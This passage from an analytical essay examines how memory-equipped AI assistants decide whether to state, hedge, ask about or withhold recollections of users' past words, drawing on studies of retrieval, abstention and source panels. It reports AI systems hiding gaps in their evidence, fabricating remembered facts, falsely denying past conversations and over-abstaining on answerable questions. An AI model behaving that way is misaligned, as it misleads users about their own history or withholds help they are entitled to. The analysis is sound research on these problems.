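| "You liked that director's last film." | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| "You said your sister might move to Lisbon." | 3 | 0.75 |
| "You told me you have no drug allergies." | 99 | 0.99 |

The opposite claim about allergies needs a different calculation. If an agent wrongly tells a user "you said you're allergic to penicillin", the user may avoid a drug they could have taken. But if the claim is right and the agent stays silent, the user may take the drug. Silence is then no longer worth 0. Let $d$ be the harm that silence does when the claim is true. The agent should speak when $p-c(1-p)>-dp$, which gives

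$$p>\frac{c}{1+c+d}$$

With $c=3$ and $d=8$, the threshold is 0.25. The agent should mention a possible allergy on fairly weak evidence, but it needs near certainty before telling someone that they have none. A single strict threshold for all health claims would make the agent withhold weakly supported allergy warnings.

The agent can also ask. Suppose a question costs the user a small amount of trouble $k$, and the agent makes the claim if the user confirms it and drops it otherwise. Asking is then worth $p-k$. This beats silence when $p>k$, and it beats making the claim outright when

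$$p<1-\frac{k}{c}$$

With $c=3$ and $k=0.1$, the agent should ask whenever its probability is between 0.1 and about 0.97. This range depends heavily on $k$, which measures the trouble of asking relative to the value of a right claim. For a film preference, $k$ might be 0.4, because remembering the preference is worth so little. If $c=0.5$, asking would then beat silence only above 0.4 and beat a plain claim only below 0.2, so the agent should never ask. Before relying on the absence of a drug allergy, it should nearly always ask.

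The calculation assumes that the user knows the answer. People usually know what they are allergic to, but they may well have forgotten what they told an agent in March. "Do you have any drug allergies?" is therefore a better question than "Did you tell me you had none?"

### Searching again

An agent that finds too little on its first search can search again before deciding whether to withhold an answer or ask the user a question. *Knowing What is Missing* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MemR³, a program that manages repeated searches of an existing memory store. After each search, a language model updates a list of the evidence it has and a list of gaps. If asked how many months passed between two dog adoptions, it might record that Toby's was on 11 July 2023 and that Buddy's date is missing. It then writes a new query about Buddy, and the search skips everything it has already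 returned. The model can also pause the search to reason about the evidence it has, and it answers after at most five rounds.

On LoCoMo, searching the memory store in repeated rounds, rather than once, raised the share of correct answers from 75.5% to 81.6% with GPT-4o mini and from 79.5% to 86.8% with GPT-4.1 mini. For 192 questions, the first search found none of the dialogue that contained the answer. Further rounds recovered 34% of that dialogue with GPT-4o mini and 48% with GPT-4.1 mini. An agent that stopped after one search would have withheld many recollections that it could have supported by searching further.

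MemR³ never withholds an answer, though. When it runs out of rounds, it answers with what it has, and its instructions tell the model not to mention missing information. Du and colleagues also left out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which test whether an agent can be tricked into answering when it should decline. Their results support searching again but don't show when an agent should stop and decline to answer.

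An agent could use the list of gaps to give a reply such as "You adopted Toby in July 2023, but I can't find when you got Buddy." However, a rule to abstain while any gap remains would be too strict. In one test case, the model had found that a painting dated from 2022, which was the right answer, but it kept searching for the exact date until its rounds ran out. The rule would have suppressed that correct answer. It would be better to withhold only the missing detail, an option that Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) later added to the model of answering and skipping.

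The lists also lose evidence. Du and colleagues checked 152 questions by hand and found that the searches had retrieved the crucial evidence for 129 of them, but the lists had kept it for only 105. The answers were right for 90.5% of the questions where the lists kept the evidence and 4.2% of those where they lost it.

### Scoring each memory

The threshold rule needs a probability for each claim. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MMA*, describe a system called the Multimodal Memory Agent that computes something similar for each memory it retrieves:

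$$C=w_sS+w_tT+w_aA,\qquad T=2^{-\Delta t/h}$$

$S$ is a fixed score for the source's reliability. $T$ halves each time the memory's age $\Delta t$ increases by the half-life $h$. $A$ measures how well the memory agrees with related ones. The weights $w$ sum to 1. The system relies more on memories with high scores and can abstain when the scores are low.

For recollection claims, this formula mixes up whether the user said something with whether it is still true. The age of a memory matters a lot to whether the sister still plans to move, but not to whether the user said in March that she might. A two-year-old transcript is as good a record of the user's words as yesterday's. Agreement can also mislead, because a summary and an inference made from the same remark will agree without adding support.

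The measured gains are small. On LoCoMo, a version without the agreement term gave 298 wrong answers, compared with 317 for MIRIX, the system it builds on. On FEVER, a test in which a system checks factual claims and can reply that there isn't enough information, the two were about equally accurate (59.9%). The Multimodal Memory Agent abstained on an average of 226.3 of 500 claims, and more than half of those abstentions (122.6) were mistakes, because the evidence was enough to settle the claim.

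Lu and colleagues also scored the systems with a measure that gives 0.2 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer. The Multimodal Memory Agent won by 0.6484 to 0.6468. The published figures are consistent with giving the 0.2 points only to mistaken abstentions, since justified ones already count as right answers. Some credit for mistaken abstentions is reasonable, because a needless "I don't know" usually does less harm than a wrong answer. But if the score works this way, more than half of the agent's 0.0016-point lead comes from abstaining by mistake more often.

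Their own benchmark is stricter. It consists of long conversations in which a reliable speaker and an unreliable one disagree, and some of the disagreements can't be settled. On those, a system earns credit for holding back and loses points for giving a verdict. The agent wasn't trained on this reward. MIRIX got a perfect 1.00 on the cases with no valid evidence, but 0% on the cases where a picture proved the unreliable speaker right, because its searches had failed to find the conflicting evidence. On the cases that couldn't be settled, 83.3% of its refusals cited a lack of information. A perfect abstention score can therefore be a sign that an agent's search is failing. The Multimodal Memory Agent scored 0.69 on the cases without valid evidence when it read descriptions of the pictures, and -0.38 when it saw the pictures themselves.

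### Memories held in a model's weights

A retrieval system can detect that its search found nothing relevant, but missing information is harder to detect when the memories are inside the model. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared retrieval with fine-tuning, which here means training a small add-on to the model's weights on one user's history. Deng created 50 users with short conversation histories and asked 12 questions about each, half of them about facts that weren't in the history. All the systems in the table used the same small open model.

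| System | Correct on facts in the history | Declined on facts not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, told to decline if nothing relevant turns up | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuning for each user | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuning, with a similar instruction to decline | 70.7% | 53.3% |

The 73.7% comes from Deng's results table, while the introduction gives 56.3%. By either figure, the fine-tuned model both recalled and fabricated far more. The instruction to decline helped it a great deal and lowered recall by only three points.

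The threshold rule can also compare whole systems, here on one question about a fact in the history and one about a fact that isn't there. If every miss on the first question counts as harmless silence, retrieval is worth $0.353-0.010c$ and fine-tuning with the instruction is worth $0.707-0.467c$, so retrieval is better when $c$ is above about 0.8. But the reply specified in Deng's instruction, "no, we have not discussed that", is a false denial when the fact is in the history. If each miss does as much harm as a false recollection, the values become $0.353-0.657c$ and $0.707-0.760c$, and fine-tuning is better until $c$ reaches about 3.4. The reply "I couldn't find a record of that" would be much closer to the harmless silence that the rule assumes.

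The wording of Deng's questions also hinted at whether the fact was in the history. A small classifier that read only the question could tell with about 89% accuracy. For example, one question about an absent fact asks whether the person has ever mentioned a peanut allergy, while one about a present fact asks which city the person lives in. Real users' questions would probably contain fewer such clues, so a system might decline less reliably in practice.

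*Some Memories Must Fade*, by Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), observes that models tend to make up an answer when they have only a weak trace of a fact, and describes a way to train them to abstain instead. The system writes each fact into a small part of an add-on to the model, using more training steps for facts that should last. The traces then fade with time, each at its own rate. A second add-on is trained to read them. During that training, the target answer to a question about a fact written with 20 steps is "Unknown" 90% of the time, while for a fact written with 150 steps it is always the fact itself.

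Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested this on 909 invented timelines, each covering two to four years of a user's life. The system gave the right value for 68% of the facts that were still valid and answered "Unknown" for 59% of those that had expired. The best of the standard methods for adding knowledge to a model recalled 82% but never abstained. A system can therefore learn to abstain when a memory trace is weak, although the test used a very small model and fixed sentence templates with placeholders such as "FRUIT_4" in place of real words.

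However, the strength of a trace doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. It depends on how long the system predicted the fact would matter and how often the fact came up, so a guess that the system stored deeply would come back as a confident answer. When a trace fades, the system also loses its record of what the user said. "You told me in March that you were living with your sister" remains true after the user moves out, but the agent can no longer say it.

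### The cost of too much silence

An agent that declined every question would never make a false recollection claim. To catch this, Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, uses a measure called Youden's $J$:

$$J=P(\text{decline}\mid\text{unanswerable})-P(\text{decline}\mid\text{answerable})$$

An agent that always declines or never declines scores 0. To score agents this way, a memory benchmark needs both questions that the agent's memory can answer and questions that it can't. It should report how often the agent declines needlessly separately from how often it invents an answer, since these errors do different kinds of harm.

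Withholding a correct recollection can cause more than minor inconvenience. A user who told the agent in spring that their father had died, and who now wants help with a message to the family, may be hurt to read that the agent has no record of a father. An agent may also let a doubtful note shape its advice without mentioning it. If a claim is too weak to mention, it is usually too weak to act on, except where caution takes little effort, as with a possible allergy.

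Letting models decline doesn't seem to make over-abstention inevitable. Aggarwal gave 12 models 864 questions that they could answer from data in the prompt and let them decline, but they never did. The worst over-abstention in memory systems seems to come from poor searches that leave the evidence out of the prompt. MIRIX is one example, and the retrieval system in Deng's test, which missed almost two-thirds of the facts it should have known, is probably another. Better searches would reduce over-abstention without making the agent answer on weaker evidence. The most accurate memory systems in Spencer's tests made the opposite mistake and hardly ever abstained.

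### Stating one probability and acting on another

The threshold rule also assumes that an agent acts on its own estimate. Koriat and Goldsmith's students did, and their decisions to answer followed their confidence closely even when it was misplaced. Aggarwal's main experiment, published in August 2026, suggests that language models do so less consistently.

It used questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The 12 models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when the prompt contained only the question, and 54.0% of the time when it also included a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Yet the probabilities barely changed, with their average distance from 50% growing from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

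In a related test, the panel raised the answer rate about as much when every number on it was false. Models answered 37.6% of the time with real figures and 36.8% with invented ones, compared with 24.5% with a shorter panel. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase, while four other models never answered and three nearly always did.

The stated probabilities were not sound. When models gave the price a 55% to 65% chance of rising, it rose only 35% of the time, and overall their forecasts scored worse than a constant 50%. But they were right to stay near 50%, and this makes the gap between probability and action less serious than it looks, because a user who reads "about 58%" can tell that the model is unsure. When Aggarwal counted only answers at least 15 points away from 50%, the rate with the full panel was 7.5% instead of 54.0%. By the threshold rule, a 58% chance justifies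 a claim only if a mistake does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right claim does good. The models should have declined under any stricter standard, but they often didn't.

These were forecasts, whereas a memory question usually has an answer that a better search could find. Still, a prompt full of retrieved notes partly resembles a market panel. A search that always returns five notes will supply five dated, official-looking sentences about the user's family even if none mentions Lisbon. These sentences could make an agent more willing to answer without making it better informed, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

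One remedy is to separate the judgment from the reply. When Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether the question could be answered, the rate fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. A memory agent could likewise decide whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question before it replies. Ordinary software could then compare the estimate with the threshold, so that the model couldn't override a low estimate, although this wouldn't correct a bad one.

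Training can also help, but less dependably. Aggarwal trained a small model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, and the model then declined or searched in all 40 of the original cases with the full panel. When the required format left no room to reason before answering, results varied widely between training runs. In one run with slightly less training data, the model gave a probability for all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency and the weather.

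## The view that agents should speak plainly and show their sources

An agent that withholds weak recollections decides for the user which ones are good enough to hear. It could instead say plainly what it remembers, link the claim to the original conversation, and let the user judge.

The main argument for this view is that a link lets the user check a claim, which hedging can't do. A user who reads "I think you said your sister was moving" can see that the claim is uncertain, but can't settle it if they have forgotten the conversation. With a link, they can open the conversation from March and find "I think my sister might move to Lisbon in June", along with whatever they wrote next. TechRadar's *After today's big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026) describes a small trial in which a reporter asked ChatGPT what they had been asking it a year earlier. The reporter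 got a detailed answer about the films of Nicolas Winding Refn, with a panel below it that linked to the old chats. They had long since lost interest in the subject, so the links were probably more useful to them than hedging would have been.

People who hold this view also find constant remarks about memory tiresome. Someone who asks for a week's dinner plan doesn't want to read "I remember that you're vegetarian" under Monday and "you once told me you dislike coriander" under Tuesday. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) points out that such remarks can also be unsettling.

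Anthropic and OpenAI have been trimming caveats in general. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) shows that Anthropic's published instructions for its model Fable 5.1 call for brief disclaimers, with most of the reply on the main answer. OpenAI meant its March 2026 update to ChatGPT to reduce both unnecessary caveats and overly assertive phrasing, according to *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (OpenAI, 2026), a partly translated copy of its release notes.

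### Silent use and visible sources

Speaking plainly and showing sources often go together, but an agent can do either without the other. Suppose the user asks for Christmas ideas, and the agent has found the March message.

| | No source | Link to the March chat |
|---|---|---|
| The reply doesn't mention memory | "You could fly to Lisbon on 19 December." | The same reply, with the link below it |
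| The reply mentions memory | "You said your sister might move to Lisbon. You could fly there on 19 December." | The same reply, with the link below it |

If a reply neither mentions the memory it uses nor links to it, the user has no chance to correct that memory. A link alone gives a curious user that chance, but the reply gives them little reason to look.

A visible source can also help other people judge the advice. Wadsworth Kaplan of OpenAI told Axios that she asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. A nurse can assess such a recommendation much more easily when the patient knows which results it came from.

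Some of the sample replies that OpenAI published with its 2026 memory update state what the system remembers without mentioning a past conversation. When a user asks what to buy for their underwater photography setup, the reply begins by naming the camera, the housing and two models of flash. A user who has sold one of the flashes would notice the error at once. In a sample from the older system, a user who is back home wants takeaway food, and the reply begins with the time in Singapore. The memory is out of date, but the user can see the mistake in the first line.

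Stating an assumption this way takes few words and works well for facts the user knows, such as which camera they own. Other parts of the samples are harder to check. In a travel plan, the model advises against food stalls on the first night "because you dislike cramped solo seating" and calls the user's need for air conditioning "unusually strict", without showing whether the user said these things or the system inferred them.

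Memory can also affect a reply before the model starts writing. ChatGPT may use a remembered location or diet to word its web searches, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A reply could then cite real restaurant websites, and the user might not realise that memory had narrowed the choice.

Users who dislike hearing about a subject can select "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says this reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete its source. The company also describes the option as a change to personalisation, but it's unclear whether the information can still shape replies that don't mention it. If it can, users will find its influence harder to notice.

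### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show

ChatGPT began linking its answers to past chats in January 2026 for Plus and Pro users. "Any past chat used to answer your question now appears as a source," OpenAI wrote in a release note quoted by Business Today (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced memory sources on all consumer plans. An icon below the reply opens a list of the saved memories, past chats and custom instructions that helped personalise it. Plus and Pro users may also see files and emails. Users can correct an item, delete it or mark it as not relevant. This time, OpenAI added that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

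The June update added a memory summary, an overview of the information ChatGPT has about the user. The user can highlight a passage and correct it, or type a correction below the summary. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that aren't displayed individually. A fact could therefore shape a reply without appearing in the source list or the summary.

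When Claude searches old chats, a feature for paying users, its reply includes citations that link to them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude also writes short files about the user during conversations, sorted by topic, and users can read, edit or delete each one, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic describes citations only for searches, so a user might be able to trace a claim about the sister to March if Claude found it by searching, but not if Claude read it in a topic file.

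Other agents could usefully copy the notice that Claude shows when it saves something about a sensitive subject such as health, which it does only if the user allows it. The notice lets the user review what was saved while they still remember what they said. If a notice in March had read "Saved: your sister is moving to Lisbon", the user could have replied "only maybe". Notices for every saved fact would soon become as tiresome as constant remarks, so they probably suit only important facts.

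Google has promised less. When Gemini first began to use past chats, Google said that it "may indicate" when it did so (Citron, 2025). Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* describes a "Previous chats" label below the reply and says that Gemini may occasionally display it incorrectly. Google's *Personal Intelligence* says that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used from connected sources, and that users can ask if it doesn't, for example with "Did you use any info from past chats" (9to5Google, 2026). In November 2026, Google also began to offer a memory summary that users can edit, officially for adults in the US on a paid plan (Keverenge, 2026).

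The answer to such a question is also generated text, so it can be wrong. Gemini has had a better test, a Google option called "Try without personalization" that regenerates a reply. If Lisbon disappears from the Christmas ideas, memory probably put it there. But replies vary between attempts anyway, so a single comparison is weak evidence, and it can't show whether the memory was right.

These displays don't show how the companies instruct their models to talk about memory, but Anthropic publishes the core of Claude's system prompt. In the April 2026 version for Opus 4.7 (*System Prompts*, 2026), Anthropic tells Claude to check for a suitable tool before replying that it has no access to memory or past conversations, which guards against one kind of false denial.

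But Anthropic doesn't publish the whole prompt. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a feature that its published prompt doesn't mention, the model described detailed rules for it. The model said these rules came from separate blocks, and that other blocks covered memory and past chats. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but the rules must have had some source outside the published prompt. The public therefore can't check whether Anthropic tells Claude when to use "you said". OpenAI's Model Spec gives general advice, described earlier, to work memory in silently or naturally. Google's statement about referencing or explaining is a promise to users, and its instructions to the model may differ.

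### What a source panel can't settle

An incomplete list of sources can mislead someone who treats it as complete. VentureBeat raises this problem for companies that already log which documents their software retrieves. ChatGPT's list gives them a second account of what went into an answer, and VentureBeat advises them to decide in advance which to believe if the list and the log disagree.

Even a complete list of sources would show only what influenced a reply, and those sources may not support what the reply says. OpenAI describes them only as information that contributed to personalisation, so the March chat could correctly be listed below "Your sister has found a flat in Lisbon", even though the chat never mentions a flat.

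A link to a consolidated note is worse, because opening it can make a mistake look confirmed. If the reply is "Your sister is moving to Lisbon" and its source is the saved memory "User's sister is moving to Lisbon", the two match, but the link shows only that the note exists. Gaertner (2026) writes in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that a memory log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

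Sometimes the original words are no longer available. ChatGPT and Claude can both keep a saved memory after the chat it came from is gone, so deleting the March conversation may leave nothing to check the note against. Gaertner also describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for pasting memories from other assistants into Gemini. A user could move the note about Lisbon to Gemini this way while the conversation it came from stayed with another company.

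The text of a response can also reach people who can't see the panel listing its sources. OpenAI leaves memory sources out of shared chats, which protects the user's privacy. But if the user shares the Christmas plan with the sister, she may read that she is moving to Lisbon with no indication of where the claim came from.

Speech has the same limitation, and more people now talk to these agents. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that voice use had nearly doubled since ChatGPT's current voice model launched in July. That model can use memory, and Gemini's spoken mode gained access to past chats in mid-2026, according to Android Authority. ChatGPT streams text beside its speech, so an app could put links there, but users who are cooking won't see them and drivers shouldn't look at them.

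Panels also help only the people who open them. OpenAI describes how to use the sources but gives no figure for how often people do. The rate matters a great deal. Let $w$ be the share of recollection claims that are wrong, $o$ the chance that the user opens the source, and $d$ the chance that they then notice the mistake. If users open sources equally often for right and wrong claims, the share of claims that are wrong and go unnoticed is

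$$w(1-od)$$

With illustrative values of $w=0.1$ and $d=0.9$, this is 5.5% if users open half the sources and 9.8% if they open one in fifty. If the link leads to a note that repeats the mistake, $d$ is close to zero and opening the link hardly helps.

People are more likely to check a claim that surprises them. Most users would open the source for "your sister lives in Lima" but accept "your sister is moving to Lisbon" because it sounds familiar. The mistakes that remain would tend to be the plausible ones. Developers could reduce this problem by having software compare every claim with its source before the user sees the reply, which would also protect people who never open the panel.

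### Using a link and a careful sentence together

These limits don't justify hiding sources, and designers can use both links and careful wording. "You said your sister might move to Lisbon" is as short and plain as "You said your sister was moving to Lisbon". The complaint about tiresome caveats doesn't apply here, because "might" expresses only the user's own doubt.

For the Christmas question, the agent could combine the two as follows.

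| What the system has | Reply | Label on the link |
|---|---|---|
| The March message | "If your sister did move to Lisbon, as you thought she might, you could spend Christmas there." | Your message, 12 March |
| Only the saved note | "I have a note about your sister moving to Lisbon. Did she go? If so, you could visit her at Christmas." | Note written by the assistant, March. Original chat deleted. |
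| Only the April question about rents | "I gathered your sister was interested in Lisbon. If she lives there now, you could visit her at Christmas." | Your question about rents, April |

Readers can see from the sentence how firm the claim is without opening the link, and those who doubt it can open the link to check the evidence. The label matters most in the second row, because without it the user could mistake the assistant's note for their own words. A link to the exact message is better than one to the whole chat, where the user might have to scroll through fifty unrelated messages.

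When the agent speaks aloud, it can put the essential part of the label into the sentence, as in "In March you thought your sister might move to Lisbon", and leave the link in the written transcript. When it recommends a film, it could leave memory out of the sentence and include a link for anyone who wonders why it suggested that film.

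## What a retrieved memory or an empty search shows about the past

Before an agent can label a source "Your message, 12 March" or choose between "you said" and "I gathered", it has to judge how well its evidence supports the claim. Most of that evidence comes from a search, which returns either some text or nothing. Either result should change how likely the agent takes a recollection claim to be. The size of the change depends on how often the same result would turn up if the claim were false. For a claim with probability $p$ before the search and a search result $E$, Bayes' rule gives

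$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid E)}{P(\text{false}\mid E)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{true})}{P(E\mid\text{false})}$$

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the result is no evidence either way. If it is 4, even odds become 4 to 1, so a probability of 50% rises to 80%.

### Notes on the right subject

In *Application-Layer Dual Memory for Conversational AI*, Jena, Padmanabhan and Arumugam (2026) measured how well similarity scores pick out relevant passages in their system, CALMem. They labelled the relevant passages by hand for 120 queries from real conversations and tried six cut-offs. CALMem's usual cut-off is 0.4.

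| Lowest score allowed | Passages retrieved per query | Share of them relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.30 | 4.6 | 0.61 |
| 0.35 | 4.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 3.8 | 0.74 |
| 0.45 | 2.9 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.81 |

Higher-scoring passages are more likely to be relevant, but a strict cut-off also removes many relevant ones. Multiplying the last two columns gives roughly 2.8 relevant passages per query at a cut-off of 0.40 and 1.5 at 0.50. The stricter cut-off removes two passages per query, and about two-thirds of the removed passages are relevant. Around a fifth of the remaining passages are still irrelevant.

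CALMem also writes each passage's similarity score into the prompt, such as "sim: 0.87" beside the title of the old session. Even a relevant passage may be out of date, concern another person or record only an inference, but a model could easily mistake this score for an 87% chance that the passage is right. CALMem's search doesn't account for time, so a question about the latest discussion of the sister may bring back an older one whose wording is closer to the question.

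*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with memories that match a question's topic but don't help answer it. The benchmark has 1,700 questions covering 20 users, built from the LoCoMo conversations. A hundred of the questions are designed to resemble something in the user's history without being about the user, as when someone who has talked a lot about their own shellfish allergy asks how such allergies develop in general. The notes that one memory system, MemU, retrieved for these questions had an average similarity of around 0.8, so no sensible similarity cut-off would have removed them. GPT-4o mini scored 99.6 out of 100 for keeping personal details out of its answers when it had no memory, but between 36.6 and 59.0 with each of four memory systems.

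### One strong match or several weak ones

The pattern of scores may be more informative than their height. If one note scores far above the rest, the search has probably found something specific, whereas ten similar scores suggest that it has found nothing in particular. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, turn this idea into a number. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, they divide each of the $k$ scores $s_i$ by the total and compute

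$$\hat s_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{-\sum_i \hat s_i\log \hat s_i}{\log k}$$

The reliability $\rho$ is 1 when one note has the whole score and 0 when all notes score the same. If a search returns five notes with scores of 0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, $\rho$ is about 0.52. With scores of 0.82, 0.41, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.37, which many people would also call a clear winner, $\rho$ is only about 0.04. So $\rho$, like a cosine, is not a probability of being right. It also tends to fall as the search returns more notes.

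PreCoMem uses $\rho$ to decide when to change its memory. If a user says something that conflicts with a stored belief, the system multiplies the strength of the conflict by $\rho$ and corrects the belief only if the result exceeds 0.6. After a diffuse search, it leaves the belief unchanged. When Zhong and colleagues removed this adjustment, accuracy on LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini fell from 73.6% to 56.8%. They also report that concentrated scores go with more precise evidence. These results are good evidence for using $\rho$ to prevent hasty changes to memory, but they didn't use it to choose the wording of answers.

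It would need some changes for that purpose. Dividing by the total discards the overall level of the scores, so a poor match with nothing near it gets the same $\rho$ as an equally isolated excellent match. $\rho$ also falls if a user discussed the sister's plans in March, April and May, because three good messages share the score, even though three messages are better evidence than one. An agent could use $\rho$ alongside a minimum score, and count notes that make the same claim as a single note.

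PreCoMem also tries to keep inferences separate from facts. It stores a guess about the user as a hypothesis with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.59, and promotes it to a fact when its confidence reaches 0.80. Each supporting turn raises the confidence from $w$ to $w+\eta(1-w)$, where a language model chooses the strength $\eta$. With $\eta=0.3$, a guess that starts at 0.55 rises to 0.69, 0.78 and then 0.85, so three supporting turns are enough to promote it. The promotion can't be reversed. The guess may well be true by then, but the user still hasn't stated it, so an agent that treats every "fact" as something the user said would wrongly reply "you told me". PreCoMem links each belief to the turns behind it, so an agent could check what the user actually said.

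### Whether something later overturned it

A retrieved message can be genuine and still describe a situation that has ended. *ConvMemory v3* (Pan, 2026) describes a check for a later memory that overturns the retrieved one. The check has to take into account what the question is about, because a message about a new job overturns an old note about the user's employer but has no bearing on a note about their home town, even though all three concern the same person.

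In the research version, two small classifiers each estimate the probability that the later memory directly overturns the earlier one. The system multiplies these estimates, $m_1$ and $m_2$, so both have to be high. It then multiplies the result by the smaller of two other probabilities, namely that the later memory reports a change at all and that the change is of the kind that overturns something:

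$$\text{score}=m_1\,m_2\,\min(p_{\text{change}},\,p_{\text{overturn}})$$

The released version uses a single classifier that also takes the user's question as input. Pan tested it on questions about current facts, with both current and outdated answers in the store. Without the classifier, the current fact ranked first 45.1% of the time. When the system moved outdated memories down the list, this rose to 95.7%. It moved 92.9% of the outdated memories and left 99.4% of the others in place, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 155. A classifier without the question as input never moved anything, but its accuracy was still 87.5% because only one memory in eight was outdated.

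Even a likelihood ratio of 155 doesn't make a warning reliable when outdated memories are rare. An audit of 100 promising candidates in LoCoMo found only three memories that a later memory had clearly overturned, and the rate among ordinary memories is presumably lower. If that rate were 3 in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, only about one warning in three would be correct. By default, the software therefore marks the memory "possibly_outdated" without changing the order.

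That default also suits recollection claims better, because a later correction doesn't change what the user said in March. If the system ranked the March message lower, an agent asked about that conversation might fail to find it. With both messages and a warning, it could reply, "In March you thought she might move, but in May you told me she was staying." The check can't help if the user never mentioned the change, which is how Kwon's agents came to act on a promotion that had already ended.

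### What the model's own judgment adds

An agent could also ask the model where a piece of information came from or how sure it is. In the delayed test by Ranjan and colleagues described earlier, the models were only about 1.2 times as likely to call a word external when it came from outside as when they had made it up. If a word is equally likely to have come from either source, a model's answer that it was external raises the chance that it was to only 55%. The delay was short, since the questions began after only 10 or 20 word pairs. Copying errors explain little of this poor performance, because the models recognized only 79% of the outside words they had copied correctly as external.

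The models varied widely around this average. Most of the six could barely separate the two sources, but Llama 3.3 70B did much better. In the shorter version, its sensitivity (a standard measure that is 0 for guessing) was about 2. A model with that sensitivity that favours neither answer would be right about 84% of the time on both kinds of word, so its answer would raise the probability of a source from 50% to about 84%. Some models can therefore give useful evidence about sources, but a developer would have to test the particular model over a realistic delay.

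In the shorter version, telling the models after each answer whether they were right made Llama 3.3 70B slightly better at separating the sources, but its confidence became misleading. It tended to be surer when it was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.34, where guessing gives 0.5. Gemma 3 12B began to give the opposite of the right answer more often than not. A user who keeps correcting an agent with "no, that was your idea" can't assume that its next attribution will be better.

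Yona and colleagues estimated a model's confidence from how well its repeated answers agreed, but this method can't detect an error in the note itself. If the prompt contains "User's sister is moving to Lisbon", ten out of ten answers will mention Lisbon whether the note is right or wrong, so their agreement is almost no evidence that she is moving there.

These signals respond to different faults, so a high value on one can't make up for a low value on another.

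| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | Notes on other subjects | A wrong or outdated note on the right subject |
| Concentration of scores | A search that found nothing in particular | A single note that is wrong |
| Check for later corrections | Facts that the user has since corrected | Changes that the user never mentioned |
| The model's stated confidence | Some wrong answers, depending on the model and its training | Many mistakes about who said something |
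| Agreement across repeated answers | Details that vary from one attempt to the next | A mistake in the note itself |
| The original message with its speaker | Inferences, and advice that came from the assistant | Anything that changed afterwards |

The original message is by far the strongest evidence of what the user said. A log hardly ever contains a sentence under the user's name that the user didn't write, so the likelihood ratio is very high. The other signals are mainly useful for finding that message, judging whether it still applies, or replacing it as evidence when it no longer exists.

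### What an empty search can mean

If a user says, "I told you about my sister's move", and the agent's search finds nothing, the user may never have mentioned it. The user may also have deleted the chat or turned memory off at the time, or the search may have failed.

These cases can look identical in the agent's prompt. When memory is off, CALMem adds an empty block of text and doesn't index new messages. Deleting a session also deletes the facts stored with it. To save room, CALMem stops adding old passages once the current conversation has filled 80% of the space available to the model. Late in a long chat, the agent could therefore be unable to see a conversation that it could have quoted an hour earlier. Facts saved in other sessions appear only if the agent asks for them.

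The wording of the question also affects whether a search finds a stored conversation. CALMem found stored discussions of a ticket about 5% of the time when users searched for the exact ticket number, and about 55% of the time when they described the problem the ticket was about.

Suppose that a claim like the one about the sister's move is 80% likely to be true before the search, since people are usually right when they say they have mentioned something. Suppose also that the search finds a real conversation 70% of the time and never finds one that didn't happen. Out of 100 such claims, 80 are true, and the search finds 56 of those conversations and misses 24. It also finds nothing for the 20 false claims. That makes 44 empty searches, and in 24 of them, or 55%, the user was right. In general, if the search finds a share $r$ of real conversations, the probability after an empty search is

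$$P(\text{discussed}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)}$$

| Probability before the search | Search finds 70% | Search finds 90% | Search finds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 23% | 9% | 1% |
| 80% | 55% | 29% | 4% |

With these figures, an agent that says "we never discussed it" after an empty search would be wrong more than half the time, whereas "I can't find that" would be accurate. If a user has an 80% chance of being right before the search, an empty result can make the agent 95% sure the user is mistaken only if the search finds almost 99% of real conversations.

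Published figures are well below that. In tests by Jena and colleagues, CALMem's first five results contained 69% of the relevant passages. In *OmniMemBench* (2026), a test with long histories that include pictures, sound and video, ten retrieved entries covered 52% to 77% of the clues needed for an answer, depending on the system. These figures measure the share of evidence found. A long conversation leaves many pieces of evidence, so the chance of finding at least one of them may be higher. A single remark about a sister leaves much less to find.

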